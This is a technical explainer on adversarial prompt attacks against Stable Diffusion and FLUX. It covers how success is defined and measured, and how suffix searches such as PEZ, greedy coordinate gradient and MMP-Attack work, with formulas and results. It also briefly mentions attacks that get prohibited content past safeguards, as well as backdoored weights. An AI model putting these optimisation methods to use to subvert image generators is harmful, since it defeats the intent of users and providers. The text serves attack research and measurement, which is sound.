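# Targeted and Semantic Adversarial Attacks on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models

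## How a prompt controls a diffusion model

A text-to-image diffusion model uses neural networks to turn a written description, called the prompt, into a picture. It starts from random noise and removes it in small steps, each guided by the prompt. Stable Diffusion, from Stability AI, and FLUX, from Black Forest Labs, are two families of such models.

An adversarial attack on a text-to-image diffusion model changes the model or its input so that it generates what the attacker chose instead of what the prompt describes. For example, adding a few stray characters to the end of a prompt about a car might make the model generate a bird. Other attacks have a broader aim, such as making every picture a watercolour. The clean prompt is the text before the attacker changes it, and the adversarial prompt is the altered text. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, a survey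 by Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2024), describes an attack by Zhuang and colleagues that significantly altered images by adding five random characters to the prompt.

The route from text to image is easiest to follow in the early Stable Diffusion versions (1.x and 2.x). Larger models have since replaced them, but most attacks published up to mid-2024 used Stable Diffusion, and the newer designs keep the same outline. A text encoder turns a prompt, such as the harmless "a photo of a car", into vectors. A denoising network uses those vectors while it removes noise, and a decoder turns the result into pixels.

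### From words to vectors

The first step splits the prompt into tokens, the units that the text encoder works with. Stable Diffusion 1.x uses the text encoder of CLIP, a pair of networks from OpenAI introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021). The encoder's vocabulary holds about 49,000 lower-case words and word fragments. The words of "a photo of a car" are common enough to have a token each, so the prompt becomes five tokens, plus a start marker and an end marker. A rare string is split into fragments, down to single letters if necessary, so even gibberish gets tokens and a prompt isn't rejected at this stage for being meaningless. The sequence has a fixed length, which is 77 positions in Stable Diffusion according to *Ultra-High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2025).

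The encoder then gives each token a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of transformer layers, which mix information between positions. Radford and colleagues masked the attention so that each token draws only on itself and the tokens before it. An adversarial suffix, a few tokens that an attacker adds to the end of a clean prompt, therefore cannot change the vectors of the words in "a photo of a car". It adds its own vectors and changes the vector at the end marker, which depends on everything before it.

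The encoder produces a list of vectors, one per position, which the denoising network of Stable Diffusion uses. It also produces a single vector for the whole text, which CLIP computes from the end marker. This vector is CLIP's embedding of the text and is meant for comparing the text with an image.

### How CLIP matches text with images

Radford and colleagues trained an image encoder and a text encoder together on 400 million image-caption pairs from the internet, in batches of 32,768 pairs. A batch of $N$ pairs allows $N^2$ ways of putting an image with a caption, and only $N$ of them are right. Training raised the similarity of the right pairings and lowered that of the $N^2-N$ wrong ones. The measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between an image embedding $u$ and a text embedding $v$:

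$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

A value of 1 means that the vectors point the same way, and 0 means that they stand at right angles. If $s_{ij}$ is the cosine between image $i$ and caption $j$, times a learned scaling factor, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CLIP}}=-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ij}}}+\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ji}}}\right]$$

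The first term is the loss for matching each image to its caption, and the second is the loss for matching each caption to its image. The training code scales every embedding to length one before the comparison, so only direction affects the loss. Cosine similarity is therefore the natural way to compare these embeddings. After training, the embeddings of a photograph of a car and the caption "a photo of a car" point in similar directions.

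Comparing two texts is a little less reliable, because the loss never compares captions with each other. Captions land near each other only because they match similar images. The training captions also cover a tiny fraction of the token sequences that the encoder accepts, so nothing in training required a string of gibberish to lie far from every meaningful phrase. Many attacks exploit this by searching for strings whose embeddings lie near that of a chosen phrase, although a human reader sees no connection.

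### Adding noise and taking it away

The denoising network works on a compressed version of the picture, called the latent. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) describes the design on which Stable Diffusion is based. An autoencoder shrinks each training image to a smaller grid and can restore it with little visible loss. Shrinking each side by a factor of 8 turns a 512-by-512 picture into a 64-by-64 grid, so every later step needs far less computation.

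During training the latent $z_0$ of a real picture receives noise in many small doses. At step $t$ a share $\beta_t$ of the variance is fresh noise. With $\alpha_t=1-\beta_t$ and $\bar\alpha_t=\alpha_1\alpha_2\cdots\alpha_t$, one formula gives the result of all the doses up to $t$ at once:

$$z_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,z_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon,\qquad \epsilon\sim\mathcal{N}(0,I)$$

The variance of the noise is thus $1-\bar\alpha_t$, as in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Ho, Jain and Abbeel, 2020). Zhang and colleagues mistakenly print $1-\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$. Two steps are enough to check the formula. The second step shrinks the variance from the first to $\alpha_2(1-\alpha_1)$ and adds $1-\alpha_2$, which gives $1-\alpha_1\alpha_2$. Ho and colleagues used 1,000 steps, with $\beta_t$ rising from 0.0001 to 0.02, after which $\bar\alpha_t$ is about 0.00004 and almost nothing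 of the picture remains.

The denoising network $\epsilon_\theta$ learns to predict the noise in $z_t$, given the step number and the encoded caption $c$. Its training loss is the squared error of that prediction:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}_{z_0,c,\epsilon,t}\left[\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)\|_2^2\right]$$

The caption enters through cross-attention. Each location in the latent produces a query vector, and each token produces a key and a value:

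$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

The queries $Q$ come from the noisy image, the keys $K$ and values $V$ come from the text, and $d$ is the length of a key. An image location whose query matches the key of "car" receives mostly the value of "car", and the network uses the resulting mixture of values to predict what noise to remove there. The softmax makes the weights at each location sum to one, so any weight that goes to a suffix token is taken from the other tokens. A suffix can therefore weaken the influence of "car" without changing its vector.

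To make a new picture, the process runs backwards from pure noise $z_T$. At each step the network predicts the noise, and the sampler subtracts part of it and, in the original procedure, adds a smaller dose of fresh noise:

$$z_{t-1}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}\left(z_t-\frac{1-\alpha_t}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}\,\tilde\epsilon\right)+\sigma_t\,\eta,\qquad \eta\sim\mathcal{N}(0,I)$$

Here $\tilde\epsilon$ is the network's prediction after an adjustment that strengthens the prompt. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, trained one network both with and without the condition by blanking it at random. At each sampling step the network runs twice, once with the caption and once with an empty one, $\varnothing$, and the sampler exaggerates the difference:

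$$\tilde\epsilon=\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\varnothing)+s\left[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\varnothing)\right]$$

At $s=1$ this is the plain prediction for the caption. At $s=5$ it is five times that prediction minus four times the prediction for an empty caption. A higher scale gives images that fit the caption better and vary less. The textbook *Generative Models* (2026) lists OpenAI's DALL-E 2, Google's Imagen and the Stable Diffusion series among the systems that adopted the method. Ho and Salimans write the scale as $1+w$, so a "guidance of 4" in a test report can mean either $s=4$ or $w=4$, which is $s=5$. Guidance also multiplies whatever the text contributes, including anything an attacker added, so attack results are hard to compare without their guidance scales.

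After the last step, the decoder turns the clean latent into pixels in a single pass, producing the picture of a car.

### Why one prompt gives many pictures

Many pictures fit the prompt "a photo of a car", and random noise determines which one the model generates. The seed is a number that fixes both the initial noise and any fresh noise added at intermediate steps (*Good Seed Makes a Good Crop*, 2024). DDIM, a faster sampler that skips steps, usually adds no fresh noise, so the seed sets only the initial noise. The same prompt, seed and settings reproduce the same picture.

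The seed can affect whether an image matches its prompt, as well as the image's details. *All Seeds Are Not Equal* (2024) tested Stable Diffusion 2.1 on prompts for four objects of one kind against a given background, and found that each seed tended to place the objects in particular areas. One seed gave 14 correct images out of 16, and another gave 3 out of 16. A tester who runs a clean prompt on one seed and an adversarial prompt on another could mistake a gap of that size for the effect of an attack. Running both prompts on the same set of seeds, and using more than a few, removes most of this risk.

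### What changed in Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX

Newer models replace the older convolutional denoiser (a U-Net) with a transformer and use more than one text encoder. Stable Diffusion 3, described in *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (Esser, Kulal and colleagues, 2024), puts text tokens and image patches into one sequence for attention, so information flows both ways and the text vectors change as the picture forms. It adds noise along a straight line, $z_t=(1-t)z_0+t\epsilon$ with $t$ from 0 to 1, and the network predicts the velocity along that line. The prompt goes through two CLIP encoders and through T5-XXL, a Google language model with 4.7 billion parameters that, unlike CLIP, learned from text alone. Because training blanked each encoder at random, the model also works without T5. When human raters compared images made without T5 to images made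 with it, they preferred the former in 46% of comparisons on following the prompt, where 50% would mean no difference, but in only 38% on rendering written text. In FLUX.1, according to *SHIFT* (2026), T5 supplies the token-by-token vectors, while CLIP supplies only a single summary vector, which adjusts the whole computation together with the time step. Other models don't use CLIP at all. Qwen-Image, for example, takes its text vectors from a vision-language model, according to *DiTailed* (2026). How much these changes affect attacks depends on which encoder carries the part of the prompt that the attacker wants to override.

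### Where an attacker can act, and with what access

An attacker can target the prompt, an input image or the model's weights. The prompt is the most exposed, since every user types one. Systems that edit or vary a picture also take an input image. Esser and colleagues built an editing version of their model that receives the latent of the user's image alongside the noisy latent at every step, so anything hidden in that image reaches the denoiser directly. Truong, Dang and Le (2024) point out in *Attacks and Defenses for Generative Diffusion Models* that people download pretrained models from open platforms, which makes it easier to spread a copy with manipulated weights. One such manipulation is a backdoor, which ties a chosen trigger to a chosen output.

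How much of the model the attacker can see matters as much as the point of entry. With white-box access, the attacker has the model's architecture and weights and can compute how a small change in the prompt would change the final image. Zhang and colleagues describe one such attack, ATM, which uses gradients from an image classifier to guide changes to the prompt until the classifier mislabels the generated image. This takes a lot of computation because the gradients have to pass through the image generator.

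Grey-box access covers only part of the model, usually the text encoder. For example, the five-character attack by Zhuang and colleagues picks the characters that minimize the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the adversarial and clean prompts, without running the denoiser during the search. The survey has no middle category, so it classifies the attack as white-box. A test report that uses the same two categories may therefore call an attack white-box even if the attacker needed only a public encoder.

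An attacker with black-box access sees only a model's outputs. *PROMPTMINER* (Li, Zhang et al., 2025) works this way on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and FLUX.1 dev. It proposes a prompt, generates an image, scores that image by its CLIP cosine similarity to a target image, and repeats. It is designed to recover the prompt behind an existing picture, not to steer a model away from its prompt, but an attacker who starts from a target image can use the same loop.

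### Why the text encoder is often enough

In Stable Diffusion 1.x, the prompt influences the picture only through the text encoder's output. If two prompts give the same list of vectors, they produce the same picture when the seed and settings are the same. For example, the CLIP tokeniser converts all text to lower case, so "A PHOTO OF A CAR" and "a photo of a car" produce identical images in a model that uses only CLIP. An attacker looks for prompts with different meanings but similar vectors, for example a prompt about a car whose vectors lie close to those of a prompt about a bird.

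Searching on embeddings takes little compute. Esser and colleagues measured 0.45 milliseconds per prompt, in batches of 32, for the CLIP encoder that Stable Diffusion 1.x uses. Generating one image in 50 steps with guidance takes 100 passes through the much larger denoiser. The encoder also gives the same output for a prompt every time, while an image depends on the seed, so the search does not have to average over images from different seeds. The attacker can often get the encoder without the rest of the model, because developers of image generators have tended to use openly released encoders, such as OpenAI's CLIP, instead of training their own.

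Nearby vectors usually give similar images, but this varies a good deal between seeds and subjects. Searches for adversarial prompts also often score only the single vector for the whole text, whereas the denoiser in Stable Diffusion 1.x uses a separate vector for each token position. A prompt can therefore score very close to "bird" and still produce an image of a car.

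## Specific targets, semantic goals and mere deviation

Before running an attack, a tester has to specify which images will count as successes. Suppose the clean prompt is "a photo of a car on a beach", and an adversarial suffix makes the model draw a bird sitting on the car. The attack succeeded if the aim was to make a bird appear, but failed if the aim was to replace the car. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that pass the specified test, so the same images can give a rate near 100% or near zero depending on the test.

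In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that people who compare the success rates of attacks on AI systems often draw conclusions that the numbers don't support, because the rates measure different things or measure the intended thing badly. They mainly discuss jailbreaking, which means getting a model to break its rules. Success rates for attacks on image generators have the same problem, starting with differences in what the attacks are meant to achieve.

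### Six goals, from broad to narrow

The goals in the literature can be put in order by how many images would pass.

| Goal | Success test for "a photo of a car on a beach" | An image that passes |
|---|---|---|
| Any deviation | The car, the beach or the photographic look is missing or wrong | A photo of a car in a garage |
| Removal of content | There is no car in the picture | A photo of a kitchen |
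| A style or theme | The picture is a watercolour | A watercolour of a harbour |
| An object replaced | There is a bird and no car | A bird in a forest |
| An entity swapped, scene kept | A photo shows a bird on a beach and no car | A photo of a gull on sand |
| One reference image | The picture closely matches one chosen photo of a gull at sunset | A near copy of that photo |

An attack with the first goal is untargeted. Removal and style are semantic goals, and the last three are specific targets. Any image that passes one of the lower five tests also passes the deviation test. Every successful entity swap is also a replacement, and every replacement is also a removal. Styles don't fit into this chain, since a watercolour may or may not contain a car. Their place in the order depends on the wording, because "any drawing or painting" is a much broader goal than "a watercolour".

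*Tuning Just Enough* (2026), a backdoor study on newer models, divides goals in much the same way, with separate targets for the whole prompt, one object, the style and the action. Its object targets for "dog" range from a cat to a banana. Its action targets replace "pointing" with an action that involves contact, such as "holding". An action target is about as narrow as an entity swap if everything else in the scene must stay the same, and a tester could add it to the list.

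A good test also specifies how to classify near misses. Shahgir, Kong and colleagues (2023), in *Asymmetric Bias in Text-to-Image Generation with Adversarial Attacks*, studied entity swaps on pairs of captions that differ in one noun, such as "A backpack in a forest" and "A cabin in a forest". They sorted images by whether they matched the target caption, the original caption, or neither or both. The third class included pictures of people in a forest and pictures with both a cabin and a backpack. A test that checked only for a cabin would have passed the pictures with both objects. They counted a suffix as successful if most of its images matched the target caption, for example three out of five.

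They also required the two captions to describe visibly different images. The pair "a person in a park" and "a man in a park" fails, because a picture of a man fits both. With such a pair, the clean prompt would often pass the test without any attack.

### What authors mean by "targeted"

The word "targeted" comes from attacks on classifiers. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of attacks on computer vision systems, defines a targeted attack as one that makes a model produce a specific wrong output, and an untargeted attack as one that causes any error. A classifier chooses from a list of labels, so an attacker can specify the goal by naming a label. Image generators have no such list, and papers on attacking them define "targeted" in different ways.

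The 2024 survey by Zhang and colleagues defines a targeted attack as one that gets prohibited content past a model's safeguards, and an untargeted attack as one that changes the meaning of the image in any way. An attack that turns a car into a bird doesn't clearly fit either category, because its goal is specific but the content isn't prohibited. Shahgir and colleagues use the terms in nearly the opposite way, calling earlier attacks that induce prohibited content untargeted and their own entity swaps targeted.

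*Revealing Vulnerabilities in Stable Diffusion via Targeted Attacks* (Zhang, Wang and Liu, 2024), which shares two authors with the survey and appeared earlier that year, used "targeted" differently. It called an attack targeted if a classifier assigned the resulting image to a chosen category, which could be an object such as a toucan or a style such as watercolour. The paper notes that if a prompt about a dog produces a cat, an untargeted attack has succeeded, but an attack aimed at a third animal has not.

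*A Pilot Study of Query-Free Adversarial Attack against Stable Diffusion* (Zhuang, Zhang and Liu, 2023) uses "targeted attack" to mean one that erases chosen content, such as the bicycle in a picture of a bicycle against a brick wall. But the 2024 survey lists this work under untargeted attacks. *On the Multi-modal Vulnerability of Diffusion Models* (Yang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) sets a stricter condition for its method, MMP-Attack, which must make the target object appear and the original object disappear.

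*RIATIG* (Liu, Wu and colleagues) starts from a target image and searches for a prompt that produces a picture with similar content. Its success test was much broader than this goal suggests. A separate model compared the generated picture with 100 captions, one describing the target and 99 chosen at random. The attack succeeded if the right caption ranked first or, in a looser version, among the top three. If the target is a clock in a blue sky, almost any picture of a clock in a blue sky should pass, whether or not it looks like the target image. Ranking the captions at random would pass 1% of the time, or 3% in the looser version.

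A success rate for "targeted attacks" therefore means little unless the reader knows which test was used to measure it. A test report can avoid this problem by describing the test alongside the rate.

### How often clean prompts pass

The base rate is how often clean prompts pass the attack's success test. It is rarely zero, because image generators sometimes leave out things the prompt describes or add things it doesn't mention.

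Zhang, Wang and Liu measured how often clean prompts produce a target object or style by chance on Stable Diffusion 2.1. They paired 100 clean prompts, each about one object in a scene, with ten target objects and four target styles (animation, oil painting, sketch and watercolour). A classifier based on CLIP judged ten images for each pair. At least one of the ten passed for 70 of the 400 style pairs (17.5%) and 3 of the 1,000 object pairs (0.3%). Their description of the measure is loose, but one passing image must be enough, because the style figure was lower with fewer images, at 13.8% for five and 3.7% on average for one.

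An attack that did nothing would therefore have a style success rate of 17.5% on this test. With five added tokens, the real attack reached 28.3% for styles and 35.1% for objects. Subtracting the base rates leaves about 11 percentage points for styles and 35 for objects, a much wider gap than the raw rates show. Raw success rates generally overstate how well attacks achieve broad goals, because the model is more likely to produce an acceptable image by accident when the test accepts more images.

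The counting rule affects the base rate too. If each image passes with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of $k$ images passes is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

With $p=0.037$ and $k=10$, this is 31%. The observed figure was lower, probably because the accidental passes were concentrated on certain prompts and styles. With the same $p$, a rule of three out of five would give about 0.05%. Two testers with the same model, prompts and judge could therefore correctly report base rates of 31% and 0.05% because they used different success rules.

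Other studies of Stable Diffusion 2.1 allow comparison of more of the six goals. Yang and colleagues generated 100 images for each of 20 combinations of an original and a target object, using prompts such as "a photo of car", and ran an object detector on them. Shahgir and colleagues used a vision-language model to judge how often images from plain captions matched those captions. The match rate was 82% for captions they wrote by hand and about 70% for captions based on a photo dataset, so 18% and about 30% of the images deviated without any attack.

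| Success test | Single images that passed with no attack | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Picture doesn't match its caption | 18% and 30% | Shahgir and colleagues |
| Original object missing | 5.0% | Yang and colleagues |
| Picture in the target style | 3.7% | Zhang, Wang and Liu |
| Target object present | 1.6% | Yang and colleagues |
| Picture classified as the target object | 0.1% | Zhang, Wang and Liu |
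| Target present and original missing | 0.1% | Yang and colleagues |

The rates fall as the goals get narrower, as the ordering predicts, but the exact gaps are less reliable because the prompts and judges differ. The detector could find a target anywhere in the picture, and its targets included people, who often appear in photos of cars. The classifier scored the picture as a whole, and its targets were rarer things such as toucans and tractors. Some of the 18% and 30% may also be mistakes by the judge. Base rates depend on the model as well as the test, so a tester has to measure them again for a newer model, which takes only one more batch of images per clean prompt.

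Shahgir and colleagues use the similar term "base success rate" differently, to mean how often the plain target prompt produces the target. For the car example, that would be the success rate of "a photo of a bird on a beach". It measures how hard the target is to draw, and subtracting it from an attack success rate would make no sense.

Running the clean prompt with a random suffix is also useful, because any extra text may change the image slightly. When Yang and colleagues added four random tokens on the same model, the original object was missing from 5.4% of the images, compared with 5.0% without a suffix, and the target was present in 1.9%, compared with 1.6%. The effect was small here, but a test for mere deviation may be more sensitive to random suffixes.

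### How much of the original must survive

The tester has to decide separately how narrow the target is and how much of the original image must remain. Changing the scene to watercolour while keeping the car and the beach combines a broad target with strict preservation. Matching a reference image, as in RIATIG, is a narrow target that doesn't require keeping any of the original.

Researchers who don't write down the target in advance can easily fit one to the results. In one untargeted attack, Zhuang and colleagues added five characters to a prompt about a black bicycle against a brick wall, and the model drew robots. They suspected a link to the film *WALL-E*, because the word "wall" was next to an added "E", though adding "E" alone did not reproduce the effect. They correctly reported the result as untargeted, but someone who chose "robot" as the target after seeing the pictures could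 have reported a specific-target success. A vague target causes a milder version of the same problem, because if the goal is "a bird", the judge still has to decide whether a toy duck or a bird painted on a car door counts.

An attack can look much stronger than it is if a report omits how often the original object survives. Zhang, Wang and Liu designed their style attack to protect that object. With five added tokens, removing the protection raised the style success rate from 28.3% to 66.5%, but reduced the share of images that still showed the object from 87.8% to 71.4%.

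Preservation also needs to be compared with a baseline. The original object was recognisable in only 93.2% of the images from clean prompts, so the protected attack reduced preservation by about 5 points, not 12. The check covered only the object, so a watercolour of a car in a city would pass even though the clean prompt describes a beach.

Zhuang and colleagues designed their erasing attack to remove one thing from a picture without changing the rest much, but their reported scores cover only the thing removed. They measured the CLIP similarity between each picture and a phrase naming the erased content. The average fell from 0.229 to 0.186 with their best search method, compared with 0.223 for random characters. A picture of something unrelated would also score low on this measure. The evidence that the brick wall survived is a set of example images, which show that this can happen but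 not how often.

MMP-Attack's test doesn't require the scene to stay the same, so if the target is a bird and the clean prompt describes a car on a beach, a bird in a kitchen would pass. Its success rates therefore can't be compared directly with those for entity swaps. Zhang, Wang and Liu required the adversarial prompt to stay similar to the clean one and to avoid words related to the target. Those conditions make the attack harder to notice in the text, but they don't guarantee that anything in the image stays the same.

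For the car example, a complete test for an entity swap could be: "The attack succeeds if at least six of ten images, from seeds fixed in advance, are photos of a real bird on a beach with no car. The clean prompt gets the same test on the same seeds." For a style attack, "photos of a real bird on a beach with no car" would become "watercolours of a car on a beach".

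## Steering toward a specific object

An attacker would need to generate far too many images to find an adversarial prompt by simple trial and error. To make a prompt about a car produce a bird, for example, the attacker would add a few tokens, generate some images, check them for birds, and keep changing the tokens until enough birds appear. In *Prompt Recovery for Image Generation Models*, Williams, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024) estimated that a standard search over tokens would need at least 512 images per step. Their own searches, which avoided generating images, ran for 3,000 steps. At 512 images per step, they would have needed about 1.5 million images for a single prompt.

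Grey-box attacks need less computation because they use only the text encoder during the search. The attacker chooses a point in the embedding space that should produce the target object, then looks for tokens that bring the prompt's embedding close to that point. The attacker generates images only at the end, to check whether the attack worked. MMP-Attack, by Yang and colleagues, finds a four-token suffix this way in about six minutes on one Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics card.

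### Choosing a point to aim for

Write $s$ for the clean prompt, $a$ for the suffix and $s\oplus a$ for the two joined together. $F_T$ is CLIP's text encoder, and $G$ is the image generator. The attacker would like to solve

$$\max_a\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim G(F_T(s\oplus a))}\left[A(x)\right]$$

where $A(x)$ scores how well the image $x$ shows the target without the original object. A grey-box attacker can't compute this because $G$ is unknown. But if some vector $v^*$ would make $G$ draw the target, then a prompt whose embedding lies close to $v^*$ should have much the same effect. The problem then needs only the encoder:

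$$\max_a\;\cos\left(F_T(s\oplus a),\,v^*\right)$$

There are two natural choices for $v^*$. One is the text embedding of "a photo of bird", since that prompt produces birds. The other is CLIP's image embedding of a reference photo of a bird, since CLIP's training gave matching images and captions similar directions. MMP-Attack uses both, with a weight $\lambda$ on the phrase:

$$\max_a\;\cos(v,v_{\text{image}})+\lambda\cos(v,v_{\text{text}}),\qquad v=F_T(s\oplus a)$$

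This formula has no term for the car, but the attack can still remove the car from the image because any part of $v$ that points towards "car" and away from "bird" lowers both cosines.

The suffix cannot change the vector of "car", but it affects the padding that Stable Diffusion adds to fill the unused positions, because the encoder processes that padding after the suffix. With a four-token clean prompt and a four-token suffix, 72 of the 77 vectors that reach the denoiser depend on the suffix. This probably helps explain why an attack that scores only one summary vector can control the whole image.

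### Why use both a photo and a phrase

Yang and colleagues compared text and image embeddings on 400 prompts, made by putting "cat", "dog", "bird" and "person" into 100 sentence templates. In the text embeddings from Stable Diffusion 1.4, the four subjects were mixed together, and prompts that shared a template could lie close to each other even if their subjects differed. The embeddings of the images generated from these prompts formed separate clusters for each subject. They propose that the text encoder gives weight to every word, while an image embedding mostly reflects the main object. A search that used only the phrase might therefore match "a photo of" at the expense of the bird.

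These plots support the use of a reference photo only indirectly, because they compare images with images, whereas the attack compares a text embedding with an image embedding. Better evidence comes from a test of eight values of the weight $\lambda$, from 0 to 1, on Stable Diffusion 1.4. At $\lambda=0$ the attack uses only the photo, and very small weights gave about the same success rate. The rate rose to a peak near 0.1 and then fell quickly. So the photo alone achieves most of the peak success rate, adding the phrase raises it somewhat, and weighting the phrase too heavily lowers it. The value 0.1 doesn't mean that the phrase contributes a tenth as much as the photo, since the two cosines may vary over different ranges.

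### Searching among real tokens

The suffix must consist of tokens from the encoder's vocabulary of about 49,000, which allows about $6\times10^{18}$ four-token suffixes. At the encoder speed given earlier, 0.45 milliseconds per prompt, checking them all would take about 80 million years.

Gradients can guide the search, but they work on continuous quantities, and tokens are discrete. The encoder first converts each token to a fixed vector from a table. An attacker could adjust the four suffix vectors directly by gradient descent, but the results usually don't match any real tokens, so the attacker couldn't type them as a prompt. *Dual Inversion for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) describes this as a common failing of gradient-based methods for recovering prompts from images.

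Free vectors can also give poor images. Wen, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Hard Prompts Made Easy*, optimised eight free vectors to match a target image under CLIP and used them as a prompt for Stable Diffusion 2. On a set of web images, the generated pictures had an average similarity of 0.408 to the targets. Pictures generated from eight real tokens, found with the method below, averaged 0.697. CLIP and the generator shared a text encoder, so the difference probably arose because free vectors can raise the CLIP score without corresponding to anything the generator learned to draw.

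**Projection onto real tokens.** Wen and colleagues called their method PEZ. MMP-Attack uses essentially the same procedure:

1. Start with one continuous vector for each suffix token. MMP-Attack sets them all to the vector of the allowed word closest to the target.
2. Find the real token whose vector is nearest to each continuous vector.
3. Run the encoder on the clean prompt plus these real tokens, and compute the score.
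4. Compute the gradient of the score at the real tokens.
5. Use that gradient to move the continuous vectors.
6. Repeat from step 2, and keep the best-scoring real tokens. MMP-Attack does this 10,000 times.

If $Z_i$ is a continuous vector and $\psi_j$ is the nearest token vector, the projection is

$$\text{Proj}(Z)_i=Z_i+\text{sg}(\psi_j-Z_i)$$

Here $\text{sg}$ leaves its argument unchanged but counts as a constant when computing gradients. The expression equals $\psi_j$, so the encoder always receives a real token. Its derivative with respect to $Z_i$ is 1, so the gradient passes through to the continuous vector as if there were no projection. This is why the technique is called "straight-through".

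The continuous copy matters because single steps are usually too small to reach another token. If tokens sit at 0 and 1 on a line and each gradient step moves 0.2 to the right, a method that rounds to the nearest token after every step returns to 0 every time. A continuous copy moves to 0.2, 0.4 and then 0.6, which is closer to 1. Wen and colleagues took this idea from research on neural networks whose weights can take only a few values.

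The gradient is most accurate when the continuous vector lies near a real token, so the starting point affects the result. When Yang and colleagues tested Stable Diffusion 1.4 starting from the end marker, which their allowed vocabulary did not contain, the target appeared in 78.3% of images. It appeared in 82.0% when they started from random words and 87.2% when they started from the word closest to the target.

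**Greedy coordinate search.** This method swaps real tokens and never leaves the vocabulary. It represents each token as a one-hot vector, which has a 1 at the token's place in the vocabulary and 0 everywhere else. Looking up a token's vector in the table gives the same result as multiplying the one-hot vector by the table, and, as *ADAPT* (2026) explains, the multiplication has a gradient while the lookup doesn't. One backward pass therefore gives an estimate for every token in the vocabulary at every suffix position. If $L$ is the loss and $z_i$ is the token vector at position $i$, the estimated effect of replacing token $a$ with token $b$ is

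$$\Delta L\approx(\psi_b-\psi_a)\cdot\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i}$$

The estimate is rough because token vectors can be far apart and the loss does not change linearly between them. The search therefore uses it only to shortlist swaps, then computes the exact loss for a sample of them and keeps the best. *Prompts have evil twins* (2023) traces the method from HotFlip (2018), which estimated the single best replacement, through AutoPrompt (2020), which added shortlists, to Greedy Coordinate Gradient (2023), a well-known attack on language models.

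Shahgir and colleagues adapted it to Stable Diffusion for their entity swaps. At each of 100 steps they shortlisted five tokens per position, tested 512 prompts that each differed from the current one by a single token, and kept the best. Their score was

$$\cos(h,h_{\text{target}})-\cos(h,h_{\text{clean}})$$

where $h$ joins the vectors of all token positions into one long vector. This matches what the denoiser receives more closely than a single summary vector does. It also directly rewards moving away from the clean prompt, unlike MMP-Attack's formula.

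They expected swapping several tokens at once to work better, since CLIP's output depends little on word order. Multiple swaps succeeded for 26.4% of 1,000 suffixes, compared with 24.4% for single swaps, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### A good search score can give the wrong picture

Williams and colleagues compared greedy coordinate search with PEZ on the related task of recovering a prompt from an image. They took 100 prompts written by Stable Diffusion users, generated ten images from each with version 2.1, and searched for prompts that matched each image under CLIP. Greedy coordinate search came close to its best result within 25 steps and then barely improved. PEZ took more steps to improve, but its final prompts produced images closer to the originals. It also ran faster, because each step needs only one forward and one backward pass through the encoder.

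Greedy coordinate search also did little better than trying random swaps and keeping the best. Williams and colleagues could not explain why its gradients helped so little. They note that the ranking was reversed on language models, where greedy coordinate search succeeded at attacks where PEZ failed. The strongest search for one kind of model may therefore not be the strongest for another.

Their main finding applies to every attack in this section. All the searches produced prompts that CLIP scored as a better match for the image than the prompt that had generated it. Yet an ordinary captioning model, which did not use CLIP's score, produced prompts whose images were closer to the originals than those from the searches. On FID, a standard measure of distance between two sets of images where lower is closer, the captioner scored 270 and PEZ scored 280, compared with 210 for the original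 prompts.

Wen and colleagues saw a similar effect with prompt length. Longer prompts always matched the target image better under CLIP, but the generated images were best at about 16 tokens. A high cosine similarity doesn't show that an attack worked, so testers have to generate images and judge them.

### MMP-Attack's results

Yang and colleagues measured base rates for 20 combinations of original and target object, using each of five everyday categories (car, dog, person, bird and knife) in both roles. For the attack, they searched for one four-token suffix per combination and added it to the same short clean prompt. They again generated 100 images per combination, or 2,000 per model, and checked them with the same detector.

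For comparison, they also adapted two earlier methods to aim for the phrase "a photo of [target]". One was the genetic search of Zhuang and colleagues, with a 32-character suffix. The other was greedy coordinate search, as used in an attack called MMA-Diffusion.

| Model | Method | Original absent | Target present | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Genetic search | 19.7% | 27.4% | 14.2% |
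| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Greedy coordinate search | 49.9% | 51.0% | 43.2% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | MMP-Attack | 92.0% | 87.2% | 81.8% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | Genetic search | 18.7% | 11.1% | 5.5% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | Greedy coordinate search | 47.2% | 34.6% | 29.9% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | MMP-Attack | 95.2% | 91.0% | 86.4% |

Clean prompts and random four-token suffixes passed the full test on at most 0.6% of images, so chance explains almost none of MMP-Attack's success. Tuning the weight $\lambda$ probably doesn't explain it either, because Yang and colleagues report testing $\lambda$ only on Stable Diffusion 1.4, and the attack did even better on 2.1.

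On Stable Diffusion 1.4, the attack removed the original object without adding the target in 10.2% of images, and added the target without removing the original in 5.4%. Removing the car was a little easier than drawing the bird, and measuring removal alone would have given a success rate of 92.0%.

The comparison with greedy coordinate search doesn't show which part of MMP-Attack caused the difference in results, because the two methods used different searches and only MMP-Attack used a reference photo. Greedy coordinate search was also slower, at about 12 minutes per suffix.

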